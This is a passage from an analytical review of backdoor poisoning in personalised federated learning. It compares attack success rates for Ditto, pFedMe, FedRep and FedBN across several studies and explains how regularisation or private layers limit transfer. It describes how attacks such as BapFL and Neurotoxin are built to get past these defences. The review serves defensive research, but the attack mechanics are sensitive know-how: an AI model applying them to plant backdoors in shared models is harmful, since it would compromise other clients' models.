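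The two studies agree fairly well on CIFAR-10, where they used the same α, share of compromised clients and sampling. PGD reached 72.2% on Ditto in one and 72.1% in the other. Neurotoxin reached 69.0% for Fan and colleagues and 60.0% for Lyu and colleagues, but they configured the attack differently. Fan and colleagues confined it to the 10% of parameters with the smallest updates, while Lyu and colleagues set the proportion of masked gradients to 1%, which presumably left almost all parameters open to the attacker. Their Neurotoxin scored within four points of plain poisoning on Ditto for every dataset.

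The agreement between the two studies does not extend to CIFAR-100. Against Ditto, Neurotoxin had an attack success rate of 84.9% in the 2024 study and 65.2% in the 2025 study, while PGD had 96.9% and 58.7%. Clean accuracy differed by a similar amount, at about 77% in the 2024 study and 49% in the 2025 study, so the underlying models were far from equivalent.

The FedProx figures from the two studies are not comparable because the studies used different versions of the method. On CIFAR-10, Lyu and colleagues trained a global model with FedProx, then had each client fine-tune it on clean data for five passes. The resulting ASRs were 45 to 62% for the same four attacks. Fan and colleagues used the Ditto-like version described earlier.

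### What could explain the spread

**Trigger and network.** Qin and colleagues provide the cleanest comparisons here, because they keep the dataset, attacker and method the same. With ResNet-18, switching from BadNet to Blended raised Ditto's ASR by about 10 points and FedAvg's by 8. Moving from the small network to ResNet-18 raised Ditto's ASR by 14 to 19 points and FedAvg's by 13 to 21. The increases are similar for the two methods, so both changes seem to act mainly on the global model and, through it, on the personalised models. The most effective trigger also depends on the data, since Blended did best on CIFAR-10 and BadNet on handwritten characters.

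Neither trigger size nor network size explains the low Fashion-MNIST figures in the 2024 study. The trigger was a 10 × 10 patch covering 13% of the image, while the CIFAR-10 patch covered 6%. LeNet is a small network, which fits the pattern, but the N-BaIoT network had only four layers and Ditto's ASR still exceeded 92%.

The difficulty of a dataset predicts little by itself about how well an attack will do. Fan and colleagues suggest that attacks do better on simple datasets, since their attack success rates were highest on SVHN and lowest on CIFAR-100. But among the three image datasets in the 2024 results on Ditto, the rates were highest on CIFAR-100 and lowest on Fashion-MNIST, an easy dataset on which clean accuracy was about 92%.

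Fashion-MNIST had the more skewed split (α = 0.1) and the fewest rounds. N-BaIoT had the same α and only 50 more rounds, so skew can't fully explain the results either. The number of rounds is a more plausible factor for Ditto, whose clients take on the backdoor gradually. A client takes part about 10 times in 100 rounds and about 100 times in 1,000. In the earlier worked example, that increase raised the client's share of the backdoor from 74% to 91%. Fan and colleagues found that their ASRs with FedBN and FedRep, which share only part of the model, settled by about round 500. All the experiments by Lyu and colleagues ended sooner. Longer runs on Fashion-MNIST would test whether the number of rounds matters.

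Greater participation by compromised clients should help an attacker, and within a single set-up it often does. With FedBN on non-IID data, Fan and colleagues saw Neurotoxin's attack success rate drop by nearly 50% when they reduced the compromised clients from ten to one. *BDPFL* (2025), a paper on a defence for personalised learning, reports that attack success fell as the server drew more clients per round, and attributes this to the attackers' smaller weight in the average. That explanation works only if the number of attackers per round stays roughly fixed, because under a purely random draw a larger sample contains proportionally more of them.

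Other evidence is less clear. In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) attacked a text classifier with 5,600 clients and found only modest changes when they raised the compromised share from 0.1% to 1%. Across studies, the highest figures on CIFAR-10 even come from an attacker who participated less often. These are the 2023 results for Ditto with ResNet-18, where the attacker appeared in one round out of ten, while the later studies had about one compromised client per round. Heavier poisoning may have made up for the less frequent participation, since the 2023 experiments poisoned half of the client's images, compared with a quarter in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

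Qin and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both report a regularisation strength of λ = 0.1 for Ditto, but their penalties may pull the personalised model towards the global model with different force. Qin and colleagues write the penalty without the square, so it pulls with a constant force of λ, whereas the squared penalty pulls with λ times the distance between the two models. At λ = 0.1 and a distance of 0.1, the constant pull is ten times stronger (0.1 against 0.01), but at a distance of 10 it is ten times weaker. Fan and colleagues do not state which form they use, so a difference in the penalty could explain part of the gap between a five-point loss and a 26-point loss.

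The λ values for pFedMe are even further apart. Qin and colleagues used 0.5 on CIFAR-10, while Lyu and colleagues followed the recommendations of pFedMe's designers, whose experiments used 15 to 30. A larger λ would explain why pFedMe was safer than Ditto in Qin and colleagues' 2023 study but more exposed on CIFAR-10 in Lyu and colleagues' 2024 study. However, Lyu and colleagues found pFedMe less exposed than Ditto on their other three datasets. Because λ also affects what pFedMe's clients upload, comparing methods cannot isolate its effect on transfer. Isolating that effect requires varying λ within one method while keeping the attack the same.

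### Differences between clients

An average ASR of 70% could mean that every client's model responds to 70% of triggered images, or that two-thirds of the clients have an ASR of 100% and the rest are at the 10% floor. All three studies report only averages for the ordinary attacks. Fan and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues do show results for individual clients, but only for the new attacks they designed. Even for those attacks, the average can mislead. When Fan and colleagues tested their attack on FedBN, the average ASR was 82%, while the median client's was 90%.

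More recent work has not supplied the missing figures for Ditto or pFedMe. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) attacked a federation of four operators with a backdoor that hides engine failures. It succeeded 94.9% of the time under plain averaging, with no measurable loss of clean accuracy. But when they tested personalisation under attack, they used shared layers with private heads, and they tested FedProx only with honest clients.

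Lai and colleagues argue that researchers should ask how many clients an attack affects, and which ones. Their own attack is unusual in that all compromised clients steer the global model toward a single backdoored model that the attacker has trained in advance. With 0.5% of clients compromised, it gave 15% of benign clients an ASR above 70%, despite robust training on the server. If those clients were at 70% and everyone else at a 10% floor, the average would be 19%, the same as pFedMe's lowest figure on Fashion-MNIST, even though the backdoor would still work on 15% of clients. The clients at greatest risk were those whose data most resembled the compromised clients' data.

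## What happens when the regularisation is weakened, removed or reweighted?

Qin and colleagues (2023) found that cutting Ditto's regularisation strength, λ, to a tenth of its usual value barely lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of the clients' personalised models. Fan and colleagues (2025) found that removing the regularisation penalty lowered the ASR to about 10%, the level of a model with no backdoor, at least when the personalised model never started as a copy of the global one. When they instead concentrated the penalty on the parameters most involved in the backdoor, the ASR rose almost to that of the global model. Neither group tested enough values of λ to find the point at which transfer begins.

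### Weakening the penalty

Qin and colleagues found that the safest methods were those that let a client's model differ most from other clients' models. They tested this idea directly with Ditto, where a smaller λ gives the client's model more freedom. They attacked CIFAR-10 with the Blended trigger and lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.01, using ResNet-18 and then the small ConvNet. The ASR fell only slightly on both networks, while clean accuracy improved much more slowly during training. They took the small drop in ASR as support for their idea, but concluded that Ditto becomes more robust only by losing accuracy.

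In Ditto, λ doesn't affect the global model, so the change in ASR reflects transfer alone. The worked example is compatible with a small change. At h = 0.01, the cut in λ reduces the client's share of the backdoor from 91% to 48% after 100 sessions, but the ASR hardly changes if most triggered images already switch class at a share below 48%. An even weaker constraint from clean data would have the same effect, since at h = 0.001 the share would fall only from 99% to 73%. The result is harder to reconcile with a backdoor that clean data constrain strongly, because at h = 1 the client would have only 9% of it even at λ = 0.1.

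The unsquared form of their penalty pulls as hard as a squared penalty of strength λ/D, where D is the current distance between the two models. A lower λ lets the models drift further apart, which increases D, so the equivalent strength falls by at least a factor of ten. The backdoor still survived, so the unsquared form doesn't provide a simpler explanation.

The same mechanism probably causes the slower training. A client gains most from other clients where its own data are uninformative, for instance on features that take more than a few hundred images to learn. In the worked example, these are directions with a small h, and a backdoor probably lies along similar directions. Lowering λ weakens the pull along all of them, so if the backdoor still works at half strength, accuracy may fall before the backdoor stops working.

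Longer local training raised pFedMe's ASR by 15%, also measured with the Blended trigger, but this rise comes more from the global model than from the penalty. A Ditto client updates its copy of the global model after every batch of images, while a client in Qin and colleagues' version of pFedMe updates it only after each full pass over its data. Going from three passes to six therefore doubles the number of times a compromised client can alter what it uploads.

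The rise is consistent with this explanation, but benign clients also trained for longer, which could also have contributed. Fan and colleagues saw a similar gradual rise in ASR with FedBN and FedRep when they increased local training from 15 steps to 30 and then 45. They think longer training embeds the backdoor more firmly in the compromised clients' models, and through them in the global model. Neither study reports the global model's ASR in these runs, which would have tested both explanations.

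### Removing the penalty

Fan and colleagues ran each of FedProx, Ditto and pFedMe with the usual penalty, with no penalty and with a reweighted penalty. The table shows the ASR of the personalised models in each version. The last column gives the lowest and highest ASR of the global model across the three versions.

| Attack | Method | Usual penalty (%) | No penalty (%) | Reweighted penalty (%) | Global model (%) |
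|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | FedProx | 71.30 | 13.99 | 90.50 | 92.11–94.08 |
| Neurotoxin | Ditto | 69.00 | 10.20 | 93.20 | 95.02–95.70 |
| Neurotoxin | pFedMe | 77.90 | 10.86 | 89.07 | 90.12–91.33 |
| Neurotoxin | Average | 72.73 | 11.68 | 90.92 | 92.66–93.12 |
| PGD | FedProx | 74.54 | 10.45 | 88.93 | 90.99–93.36 |
| PGD | Ditto | 72.23 | 10.63 | 90.82 | 92.10–92.46 |
| PGD | pFedMe | 80.23 | 11.63 | 90.29 | 92.45–93.24 |
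| PGD | Average | 75.67 | 10.90 | 90.01 | 91.85–93.02 |

Without the penalty, the personalised models' average ASR fell from 72.73 to 11.68% for Neurotoxin and from 75.67 to 10.90% for PGD. The global model's ASR stayed above 90% in every run, so clients could still have acquired the backdoor from it. Four of the six figures without the penalty are within the range of the control runs without an attack, 10.1 to 11.1%. The highest, 13.99% for FedProx under Neurotoxin, means that the trigger diverted about 4% of the images from other classes.

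Fan and colleagues give no error bars, but the three global figures for each method are effectively repeated measurements, and they differ by at most 2.4 points. The actual noise could be larger if the three runs shared a random seed, but it could hardly explain drops of 57 to 69 points.

The averages for the usual runs may include the ten compromised clients, but the low figures without the penalty indicate that those clients probably didn't inflate them by much. If the compromised clients' personalised models had an ASR of 100% and all the others had 10%, the average without the penalty would be 19%. Every average observed without the penalty is lower, so either the averages exclude the compromised clients or those clients' personalised models don't acquire the backdoor from their own training.

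### Did the models have any other connection?

If the penalty is the only connection between the two models, removing it leaves a client that trains alone on clean data, so the ASR has to be close to 10% whatever the attacker does to the global model. Ditto is designed so that the penalty is the only connection. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026), a study of encrypted training, describes Ditto as completely separating the personalised model from the global one and then adding the penalty.

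The case of FedProx is less clear, because in its original form clients start from the global model in every round they join. The software library *PFLlib* (2023) classes FedProx as a traditional federated method, and Ditto and pFedMe as personalised ones. Fan and colleagues do not state how they initialised the personalised models for FedProx.

Their FedAvg results strongly suggest that FedProx's personalised models did not start each session from the global model. FedAvg has no penalty, and its clients had an ASR of 80.53% under Neurotoxin and 78.61% under PGD. If FedProx's personalised models had started from the global model, their ASR without the penalty should have been close to these figures, but it was 13.99% under Neurotoxin and 10.45% under PGD.

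The fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. When clients trained their FedBN models on clean data for another 15 steps, the length of one session, Neurotoxin's ASR fell only from 59.5% to 40.0%. If a session began from a global model with an ASR above 90%, the ASR would be unlikely to fall to 14% by the end. The personalised models for FedProx therefore almost certainly kept their own parameters from session to session, as Ditto's do. The same reasoning applies to pFedMe, whose personalised models would also have kept most of the backdoor if they had started from the global model.

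The fall to 10% therefore follows almost directly from how all three methods are defined. It is still a useful control because it confirms that nothing else in the set-up passed on the backdoor and that the triggers do not work by themselves on clean models. The part of the ASR above the 10% floor in the usual runs must have come through the penalty.

A backdoor can still survive when clients train without a penalty. Qin and colleagues had clients fine-tune the finished global model for 5, 10, 20 and 50 passes on the small ConvNet, and the Blended trigger's ASR did not change even after 50. They suggest that each client has too few clean images to remove the backdoor. If each pass took 15 steps, the client in the worked example would still have 47% of the backdoor after 50 passes at h = 0.01, which could be enough for the trigger to work.

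SCAFFOLD, which corrects each client's training steps for the bias in its data, has no distance penalty either. Fan and colleagues tested its personalised models on CIFAR-10 and found an ASR of 79.5% under Neurotoxin and 94.2% under PGD.

### Reweighting the penalty

Fan and colleagues weighted the penalty by the size of the gradients of the global model's parameters on images with the trigger. A large gradient means that a small change in the parameter has a large effect on the model's error on those images, so the new penalty penalised changes to these parameters more heavily. The average ASR of the personalised models rose to 90.92% for Neurotoxin and 90.01% for PGD, both about two points below the global model. With the usual penalty, the gaps were about 20 and 17 points.

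After correction for the 10% floor, Ditto's personalised models retained 69% of Neurotoxin's effect under the usual penalty and 97% under the reweighted one. The worked example predicts a rise like this when the directions that hold the backdoor get more weight. If the effect were proportional to the client's share of the backdoor, the penalty would have to pull about 15 times as strongly along the backdoor's direction to produce this rise.

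Fan and colleagues give no formula for the weights. They also don't specify whether they computed the gradients for the attacker's target label or the correct one, or whether the average strength of the penalty stayed at 0.1. The average strength matters because a stronger penalty on all parameters would also increase transfer. At h = 0.05, for example, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 for every parameter increases the client's share from 67% to 95%.

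Two more runs would distinguish between these explanations. One would spread the same total regularisation strength evenly over all parameters, and the other would assign the same weights to parameters at random. If only the gradient-based weights restored the ASR, the backdoor would have to depend on a particular set of parameters.

Whichever explanation is right, the test shows that personalised models can have a backdoor almost as effective as the global model's if the regularisation pulls them strongly enough towards that model. Less of it transfers under the usual penalty because the client's own training still has too much influence over the parameters that matter for the backdoor. It is less certain that a strongly regularised model can also fit the client's data well, because Fan and colleagues report no clean accuracy for these runs.

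Reweighting is not a practical attack, because the attacker can compute the gradients but cannot set a benign client's penalty. Fan and colleagues say such measures are often impractical, and they went on to design a different kind of trigger.

The regularisation term is necessary for transfer in their set-up because nothing else connects the models, and transfer vanished without it. They also call the term "insufficient to directly transfer the backdoor", which is consistent with this result in the sense that a uniform penalty does not give personalised models the full ASR of the global model. In their introduction, they go further and write that the backdoor "cannot be effectively implanted" in the personalised model, which is an overstatement for personalised models with ASRs of 69 to 80%.

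### The missing sweep of λ

Together, the two studies test Ditto at λ = 0, 0.01 and 0.1. The ASR was high at 0.01 in the 2023 runs and minimal at 0 in the 2025 runs, so it probably changes most steeply between 0 and 0.01. This estimate is rough because the studies used different attacks and networks, and perhaps different forms of the penalty.

A better experiment would vary λ over several orders of magnitude and measure both ASR and clean accuracy in the same runs. The worked example predicts the following shares of the backdoor once training has settled:

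| λ | Clean data barely constrain the backdoor (h = 0.01) | Moderately (h = 0.1) | Strongly (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 1 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

In every column, the share climbs from 9% to 91% as λ goes from a tenth of h to ten times h. An experiment that tests only two or three widely spaced values of λ can easily miss this rise. Very large values of λ need a smaller learning rate, because at a rate of 0.1 the training steps overshoot and diverge once h + λ exceeds 20.

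Such a sweep would mainly show whether ASR or clean accuracy falls first as λ decreases. If ASR falls first, a client can choose a λ that keeps most of the benefit of federated learning and little of the backdoor. Otherwise, the client might as well train alone. The results from Qin and colleagues are discouraging, because at λ = 0.01 training had already slowed markedly while the Blended trigger still worked. But with a longer run, the slower training might not have lowered final accuracy.

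*Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) examines the federated fine-tuning of pre-trained language models without any attack, and includes Ditto over a hundredfold range of λ. It measures the effect on the worst-off client. At the default λ, Ditto scored −0.520 on AG News (news articles), −0.490 on Sentiment140 (tweets) and −0.203 on PubMed (medical texts). Each score was within a few hundredths of that of purely local training. A larger λ improved the scores, but they stayed close to those of local training at every setting.

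The paper's explanation is that a personalised model fitted to twenty examples is poor, and that pulling it toward a good model does not fix this. But a large enough λ would have to make the two models the same, an objection the paper anticipates, so the range tested must end before that happens. A sweep of λ for backdoors should therefore include purely local training and the global model as reference points, and extend in both directions until the results approach both.

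These language-model results are also a reason not to assume that useful knowledge and backdoors transfer equally well. At its default λ, Ditto transferred most of a backdoor in the image experiments but brought little benefit to the worst-off client in the language experiments. A system with both properties would expose that client to the attack while bringing it little benefit. The two sets of experiments differ too much to show that such a system exists.

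An experiment could run each λ twice, once starting from models that clients keep between sessions and once from fresh copies of the global model. This would separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of copying. The runs would have to be long, because weak penalties act slowly.

Published replications of the removal and reweighting tests are hard to find. Later research has focused more on new attacks and defences. *DCInject* (2026), for example, introduces an attack on personalised federated learning that manipulates the frequency components of images. It challenges the belief that differences between clients' models dilute malicious updates enough to protect the models.

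### Loosening the penalty on suspect parameters

If tightening the penalty on certain parameters restores the backdoor, loosening it on those parameters should keep the backdoor out while losing less useful knowledge than lowering λ uniformly. No published defence for personalised learning seems to do exactly this, perhaps because a client has no direct way to identify those parameters.

One option is to reweight the regularisation by layer. *FedSurrogate* (2026) observes that backdoor attacks concentrate their changes in a small subset of layers. Its server-side defence therefore searches for malicious updates only in critical layers, where millions of clean parameters do not obscure the signal. The paper also criticises earlier defences that reweight a client's whole update evenly, because they treat layers that hold the backdoor the same as layers that hold legitimate knowledge. The same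 criticism applies to a uniform cut in λ.

A client cannot copy this approach because it receives only the combined global model, not the individual updates. A server that had identified suspicious layers could tell clients to weaken the regularisation on those layers. Clients would still lose some accuracy if those layers also held knowledge they needed.

A client could also try to reconstruct the trigger from the global model and then compute the gradients that Fan and colleagues used. They found that triggers which change from image to image are harder to recover, so this approach would suit fixed triggers best. If the reconstruction were wrong, the client would weaken the penalty on the wrong parameters and leave the backdoor's parameters under the full penalty.

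A client that cannot guess the trigger can use only its clean data to decide where to loosen the penalty. It could do so in directions that those data constrain weakly, as with the Fisher-based weights considered earlier. That would block a backdoor hidden in those directions, but it would also block much of what the client could learn from others, for the same reason that a uniform cut in the penalty slows training.

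None of these methods would help much if the client had copied the loosened parameters from a backdoored global model. The client would have to keep its own earlier values for those parameters instead, or reset them.

*BDPFL* instead uses mutual distillation, in which two models learn from each other's outputs, and applies it to individual layers. This lets a client learn from a shared model without keeping its own parameters close to the shared model's.

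Partial model-sharing is an extreme form of selectively loosening the regularisation, equivalent to setting λ to infinity on the shared layers and to zero on the private ones. The method's designer chooses the private layers in advance, usually to improve accuracy, and this choice protects a client only if the backdoor cannot work without those layers.

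## Does sharing only part of the model stop the transfer?

Sharing only part of the model blocks many ordinary backdoors, but it does not remove them from the shared layers. In FedRep and FedBN, a benign client copies these layers along with anything an attacker has trained into them. The client's private layers then determine whether the trigger still changes the prediction. On image data with skewed classes, FedRep's private classifier kept the attack success rate (ASR) of most ordinary attacks below 30%, though Neurotoxin reached 51% on a large pre-trained network. With FedBN, the ASR ranged from under 20% to 98%. An attack designed to get past private classifiers reached 94% on handwritten digits.

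### Exact copies and private layers

Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, designed FedRep on the assumption that clients can use the same features even when their labels differ. A selected client downloads the feature extractor and picks up the classification head it kept from its last session. It trains the head for many steps with the extractor fixed, then trains the extractor with the head fixed, and uploads only the extractor. The method looks for

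min over φ of (1/n) · Σᵢ [ min over hᵢ of Lᵢ(hᵢ, φ) ]

where φ is the shared extractor, hᵢ is client i's head and n is the number of clients.

FedBN keeps a different part private. Batch-normalisation layers sit between the other layers of a network and put each feature on a common scale:

output = γ · (input − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the feature, and γ and β are learned parameters. *FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) kept all four on the client and averaged everything else. It was designed for cases like hospitals that treat similar cancers but whose scanners produce images with different contrast. Most backdoor experiments instead vary the mix of classes, so they test FedBN outside its intended setting.

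A regularisation term transfers part of the backdoor to the client's model along every direction in parameter space. Partial sharing transfers all of the backdoor in the shared layers and none in the private ones, at least until local training changes them. The trigger's effect then depends on how the shared and private layers combine.

In the earlier single-neuron example, a client halfway to the global model in both the neuron's strength and its alignment with the trigger had an eighth of the full response. Under partial sharing, the client copies the alignment exactly but keeps its own strength. If that strength is zero, the response is zero. But if clean data have pushed it to half the attacker's value for some unrelated reason, the client has half the full response, four times as much as under the penalty's halfway pull. Partial sharing can therefore protect a client better or worse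 than a penalty does, depending on what its private layers have learned from clean data.

### Which layers block the trigger?

In the 2023 experiments by Qin and colleagues, FedRep protected clients better than any other method. It held the success rate of the Blended attack below 20%, compared with 97.5% under federated averaging with ResNet-18. It held the other three attacks below 10%: BadNet, SIG (which uses a faint wave pattern) and an "edge-case" attack that uses unusual real images as triggers. FedBN came second on CIFAR-10, with all four attacks below 20% on ResNet-18. The rates under 10% suggest that these tests left out images of the target class. If so, a trigger with no effect would score near zero, and the Blended trigger may still have worked on up to a fifth of the images.

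To find out which part of FedRep was responsible, Qin and colleagues plotted the features that the shared extractor computed for training images from the compromised client and four benign ones. They used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep neighbours together. Most of the triggered images formed a single cluster. Qin and colleagues concluded that the extractor had learned the trigger, but the benign clients' heads had never learned to connect it with the target class.

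The plot would be stronger evidence if it were compared with one from an unattacked extractor, because a Hello Kitty pattern laid over every triggered image might by itself make those images cluster.

One proposed explanation for FedBN's protection is that differences between clients' normalisation layers keep the trigger from activating the same neurons in every model. If so, FedBN should protect less when clients hold similar data, because their normalisation layers will be similar too. The Blended attack did succeed more often on IID data with both networks, and FedBN gave no protection on ResNet-18 when the data was IID.

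They also tested the two parts of the normalisation layer separately. When clients kept only the running statistics private, the ASR rose to 90% on ResNet-18. When they kept only γ and β private, the ASR was even lower than under FedBN, plausibly because γ sets how strongly each feature passes to the next layer, and a benign client learns its γ from clean images alone. Clean accuracy on ResNet-18 fell in both versions, though less when γ and β were private.

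### Measurements with stronger attackers

Fan and colleagues ran six ordinary attacks against three partial-sharing methods in 2025. The third, FedPAC, also aligns the clients' features and lets their classifiers collaborate. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with Ditto for comparison:

| Attack | Ditto ASR (%) | FedBN ASR (%) | FedRep ASR (%) | FedPAC ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 70.04 | 27.52 | 23.38 | 38.21 |
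| Neurotoxin | 69.00 | 59.48 | 28.41 | 82.10 |
| PGD | 72.23 | 54.81 | 20.25 | 63.45 |
| Split trigger (DBA) | 76.45 | 31.33 | 15.54 | 18.23 |
| Split trigger (FCBA) | 79.20 | 37.88 | 16.91 | 19.91 |
| Critical layers (LF-Attack) | 78.94 | 44.55 | 12.82 | 15.82 |

FedRep has the lowest ASR in every row without losing accuracy. Its clean accuracy was about 80 to 81%, compared with 77 to 80% for Ditto. After correction for the 10% floor, Neurotoxin still diverted 20% of the eligible images on FedRep and 55% on FedBN. Neurotoxin was the weakest of the six attacks on Ditto but the strongest on all three partial-sharing methods, so an attack's success against a fully shared model does not reliably predict its success against private layers. Neurotoxin did better on FedPAC than on Ditto, which would make sense if clients are safer when their classifiers differ, because FedPAC's collaboration makes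 the classifiers more alike.

FedRep protected clients less with networks larger than the ResNet-10 in the table. Neurotoxin's ASR rose to 45.2% with ResNet-18, 46.5% with ResNet-34 and 50.6% with a Vision Transformer, a different kind of network pre-trained on ImageNet. LF-Attack's ASR stayed below 21% with all three.

Other studies disagree about FedBN. In *DCInject* (2026), plain BadNet reached 94.9% on FedBN with CIFAR-10 and between 92 and 98% on three other datasets. The set-up was close to that of Fan and colleagues, with the same α, the same share of compromised clients and a ResNet-10, but it ran for 400 rounds instead of 1,000. In *BapFL* (2023), Ye, Chen and colleagues had already called FedBN's protection "negligible". They found strong protection only in FedPer, which, like FedRep, keeps the classifier private, but trains it together with the extractor.

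Part of the disagreement may come from how often the attacker takes part. Compromised clients supplied 1% of the updates in the 2023 experiments by Qin and colleagues, about 10% in those by Fan and colleagues, and, once the attack had begun, 40% in those by Ye and colleagues, where two of the five clients in every round were compromised. FedBN's protection weakens as that share rises. This can't explain the *DCInject* figures, though, where the attacker's share was again about 10%. The network may matter too. Ye and colleagues list only convolutional and fully connected layers in their networks, and FedBN has little to keep private in a network with few normalisation layers.

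Similar client data weakened FedRep as well. When Fan and colleagues gave every client an IID sample, Neurotoxin's success rate rose from 28.4 to 95.3% on FedRep and from 59.5 to 92.1% on FedBN. Even with only one of 100 clients compromised, it reached 75.3% on FedRep. But Qin and colleagues found that FedRep still protected clients whose data were IID. The number of attackers can't explain the difference, but the kind of attack might, because Qin and colleagues' attacker could alter only the compromised client's data, while a Neurotoxin attacker also controls its training.

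### Tuning the private layers on triggered images

Fan and colleagues describe the backdoor in a partly shared model as dormant, meaning that the shared layers contain it but the private layers have not adapted to it. They tested this with three groups of models. The first went through an ordinary attack. For the second, they took attacked models, froze the shared layers and tuned the private ones for 15 steps on a mix of triggered and clean images. The third was a control group of models that had not been attacked.

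| Attack | Method | Attacked (%) | Attacked, private layers then tuned on triggered images (%) | Never attacked, then tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | FedBN | 59.48 | 96.89 | 10.66 |
| Neurotoxin | FedRep | 28.41 | 98.72 | 10.52 |
| PGD | FedBN | 54.81 | 97.96 | 10.06 |
| PGD | FedRep | 20.25 | 96.01 | 11.07 |

Tuning raised the ASR to 96% or more in every case, while the control models' ASR stayed at the floor. What this shows depends on how Fan and colleagues tuned the control models, and their paper gives two accounts. In the appendix, they report using only clean data. In the main text, they write that they tuned the models "similarly to the second configuration", which implies triggered images, and they kept that wording in the version published at ICLR 2025.

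If the control models' tuning data included triggered images, the test is strong, because the same 15 steps created a backdoor on top of attacked layers but not on top of clean ones. The shared layers must then have contained something essential to the backdoor. If the data included only clean images, an ASR of 10% was guaranteed, because the control models had never been trained to respond to the trigger. The test would then confirm that the trigger has no effect on a clean model, but the tuning itself could have planted the backdoor in the second group's private layers.

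The appendix is probably right. A fixed patch changes the edges and colours that even a clean extractor computes, so a classifier trained on triggered images should learn at least some of the pattern. Control models tuned on triggered images would be unlikely to stay within about a point of the floor in all four cases. Fan and colleagues could settle this by reporting the ASR of never-attacked models whose private layers they tuned on triggered images.

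On either account, the tuned models don't represent a realistic threat, because a benign client has no triggered images to train on. The ordinary attack figures also suggest that the backdoor wasn't fully dormant, at least on FedBN, where Neurotoxin's trigger worked on more than half of the eligible images without any tuning.

### Backdoors that work with a clean classifier

The strongest evidence that the shared layers can contain a complete backdoor comes from Ye and colleagues, who studied why private classifiers resist ordinary attacks. They attribute the resistance to differences between the attacker's classifier and those of other clients. Skewed data causes some of these differences, and the attack adds more because training on triggered images also teaches the compromised client's own classifier to assign them to the target class. That part of the backdoor stays on the compromised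 client, and benign classifiers continue to classify the same features differently.

The BapFL attack places the whole backdoor in the shared feature extractor. It makes the features of a triggered image resemble those of a real image from the target class. A benign client's classifier has learned from clean data to assign such features to that class, so it can misclassify the triggered image without having seen the trigger. The attacker can't see benign clients' classifiers, so the attack also trains the extractor to work with a range of slightly different ones.

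Ye and colleagues tested BapFL mainly on FedPer, with 50 clients and α = 0.5. It reached an ASR of 94.2% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 80.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, an attacker who only poisoned data reached 14.4%, and one who also scaled up the update reached 37.2%. Some of their ASRs on MNIST are below 1%, so the baseline there is near zero and the backdoor accounts for almost all of the 94.2%. With one compromised client, which still took part in every round, BapFL's ASRs on the three datasets were 89.7%, 73.7% and 53.5%.

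Most of the gain came from keeping the attacker's classifier clean, which alone gave 78.5% on MNIST. Preparing for other classifiers added about 15 points.

Differences between clients' data still helped the defender. With very skewed data (α = 0.1), BapFL's ASR fell to 46.8% on MNIST and 18.3% on CIFAR-10, and with more even data (α = 3) it rose to almost 100% and 68.3%. A private classifier therefore protects a client most when its data are unusual, and a client can't choose how unusual its data are.

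Some triggers get past private classifiers without being designed to. Mitra and colleagues also tested their engine-failure backdoor on FedRep, with one of the four operators compromised. The trigger was an unusually low temperature-sensor reading. The attack success rate averaged 63.3% on the honest operators' models, about the same as the 61.6% on the attacker's own model.

That average is unstable, because the honest operators' ASR ranged from 14% to 100% over five runs. Mitra and colleagues attribute the lower results to runs where the selected model came from an early round, before the poison had built up in the extractor. Their task probably favours the attacker more than the image experiments do, because all four operators need a classifier that separates healthy engines from failing ones, and even an honest model classifies a cold engine as healthy.

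### Removed or dormant?

Partial sharing leaves the backdoor in the shared layers. The extent to which it stays dormant there depends on the attack and on how much the clients' private layers differ. Two further results show more directly than Fan and colleagues' control that the backdoor is in the extractor.

When clients under the BapFL attack threw away their classifiers and trained new ones on clean data, a defence called Simple-Tuning, the ASR on MNIST was still 88.7%, almost as high as with the old classifiers. Mitra and colleagues left the private heads as they were and changed only how the server combined the extractors, replacing averaging with Krum, a rule that keeps the single update closest to the others. The honest operators' ASR fell from 63.3% to 2.8%, so the poison must have reached them through the extractor.

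"Dormant" describes the backdoor in FedRep well under most ordinary attacks on skewed image data, where the trigger has a small effect. It fits FedBN less well and doesn't fit BapFL at all, because under BapFL the private classifier does what it was trained to do and still outputs the class the attacker chose. Later attacks also look for triggers that suit a clean model. Bad-PFL, by Fan and colleagues, imitates natural features of the target class, and PFedBA, by Lyu and colleagues, aligns the backdoor task with the main task.

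A client can weaken the backdoor in its copy of the shared layers by training the whole model on clean data after federated learning ends. In 2025 experiments by Fan and colleagues, 45 steps of this training reduced Neurotoxin's attack success rate from 59.5% to 18.4% on FedBN and from 28.4% to 16.2% on FedRep. While federated learning continues, each new download of the shared layers can restore the backdoor.

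Keeping more layers private reduces how much of the model an attacker can reach, and *FL-PLAS* (2025) uses partial layer aggregation as a defence. But clients also lose what they could have learned from each other in those layers. Ye and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with an eleven-layer network, varying the number of shared layers from four to ten. Sharing six layers instead of seven cut the ASR of ordinary attacks by more than 40% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1%. Sharing too few layers reduced accuracy much more. BapFL reached its 58.9% ASR on CIFAR-10 with six shared layers, so the setting that worked well against ordinary attacks did not stop it.

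## Do attacks designed for personalised learning still depend on the regularisation?

PFedBA and Bad-PFL, two attacks designed for personalised learning, reached attack success rates (ASRs) of 94% or more on Ditto, well above ordinary attacks. They usually did about as well on methods without a regularisation term, so weak regularisation no longer seems to limit them. Neither paper removed the term from Ditto while running its own attack, so it is unknown whether the attacks need it there. Bad-PFL's trigger may also work on models that nobody has attacked, in which case the personalised models have not inherited a backdoor.

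### Making the backdoor resemble the main task

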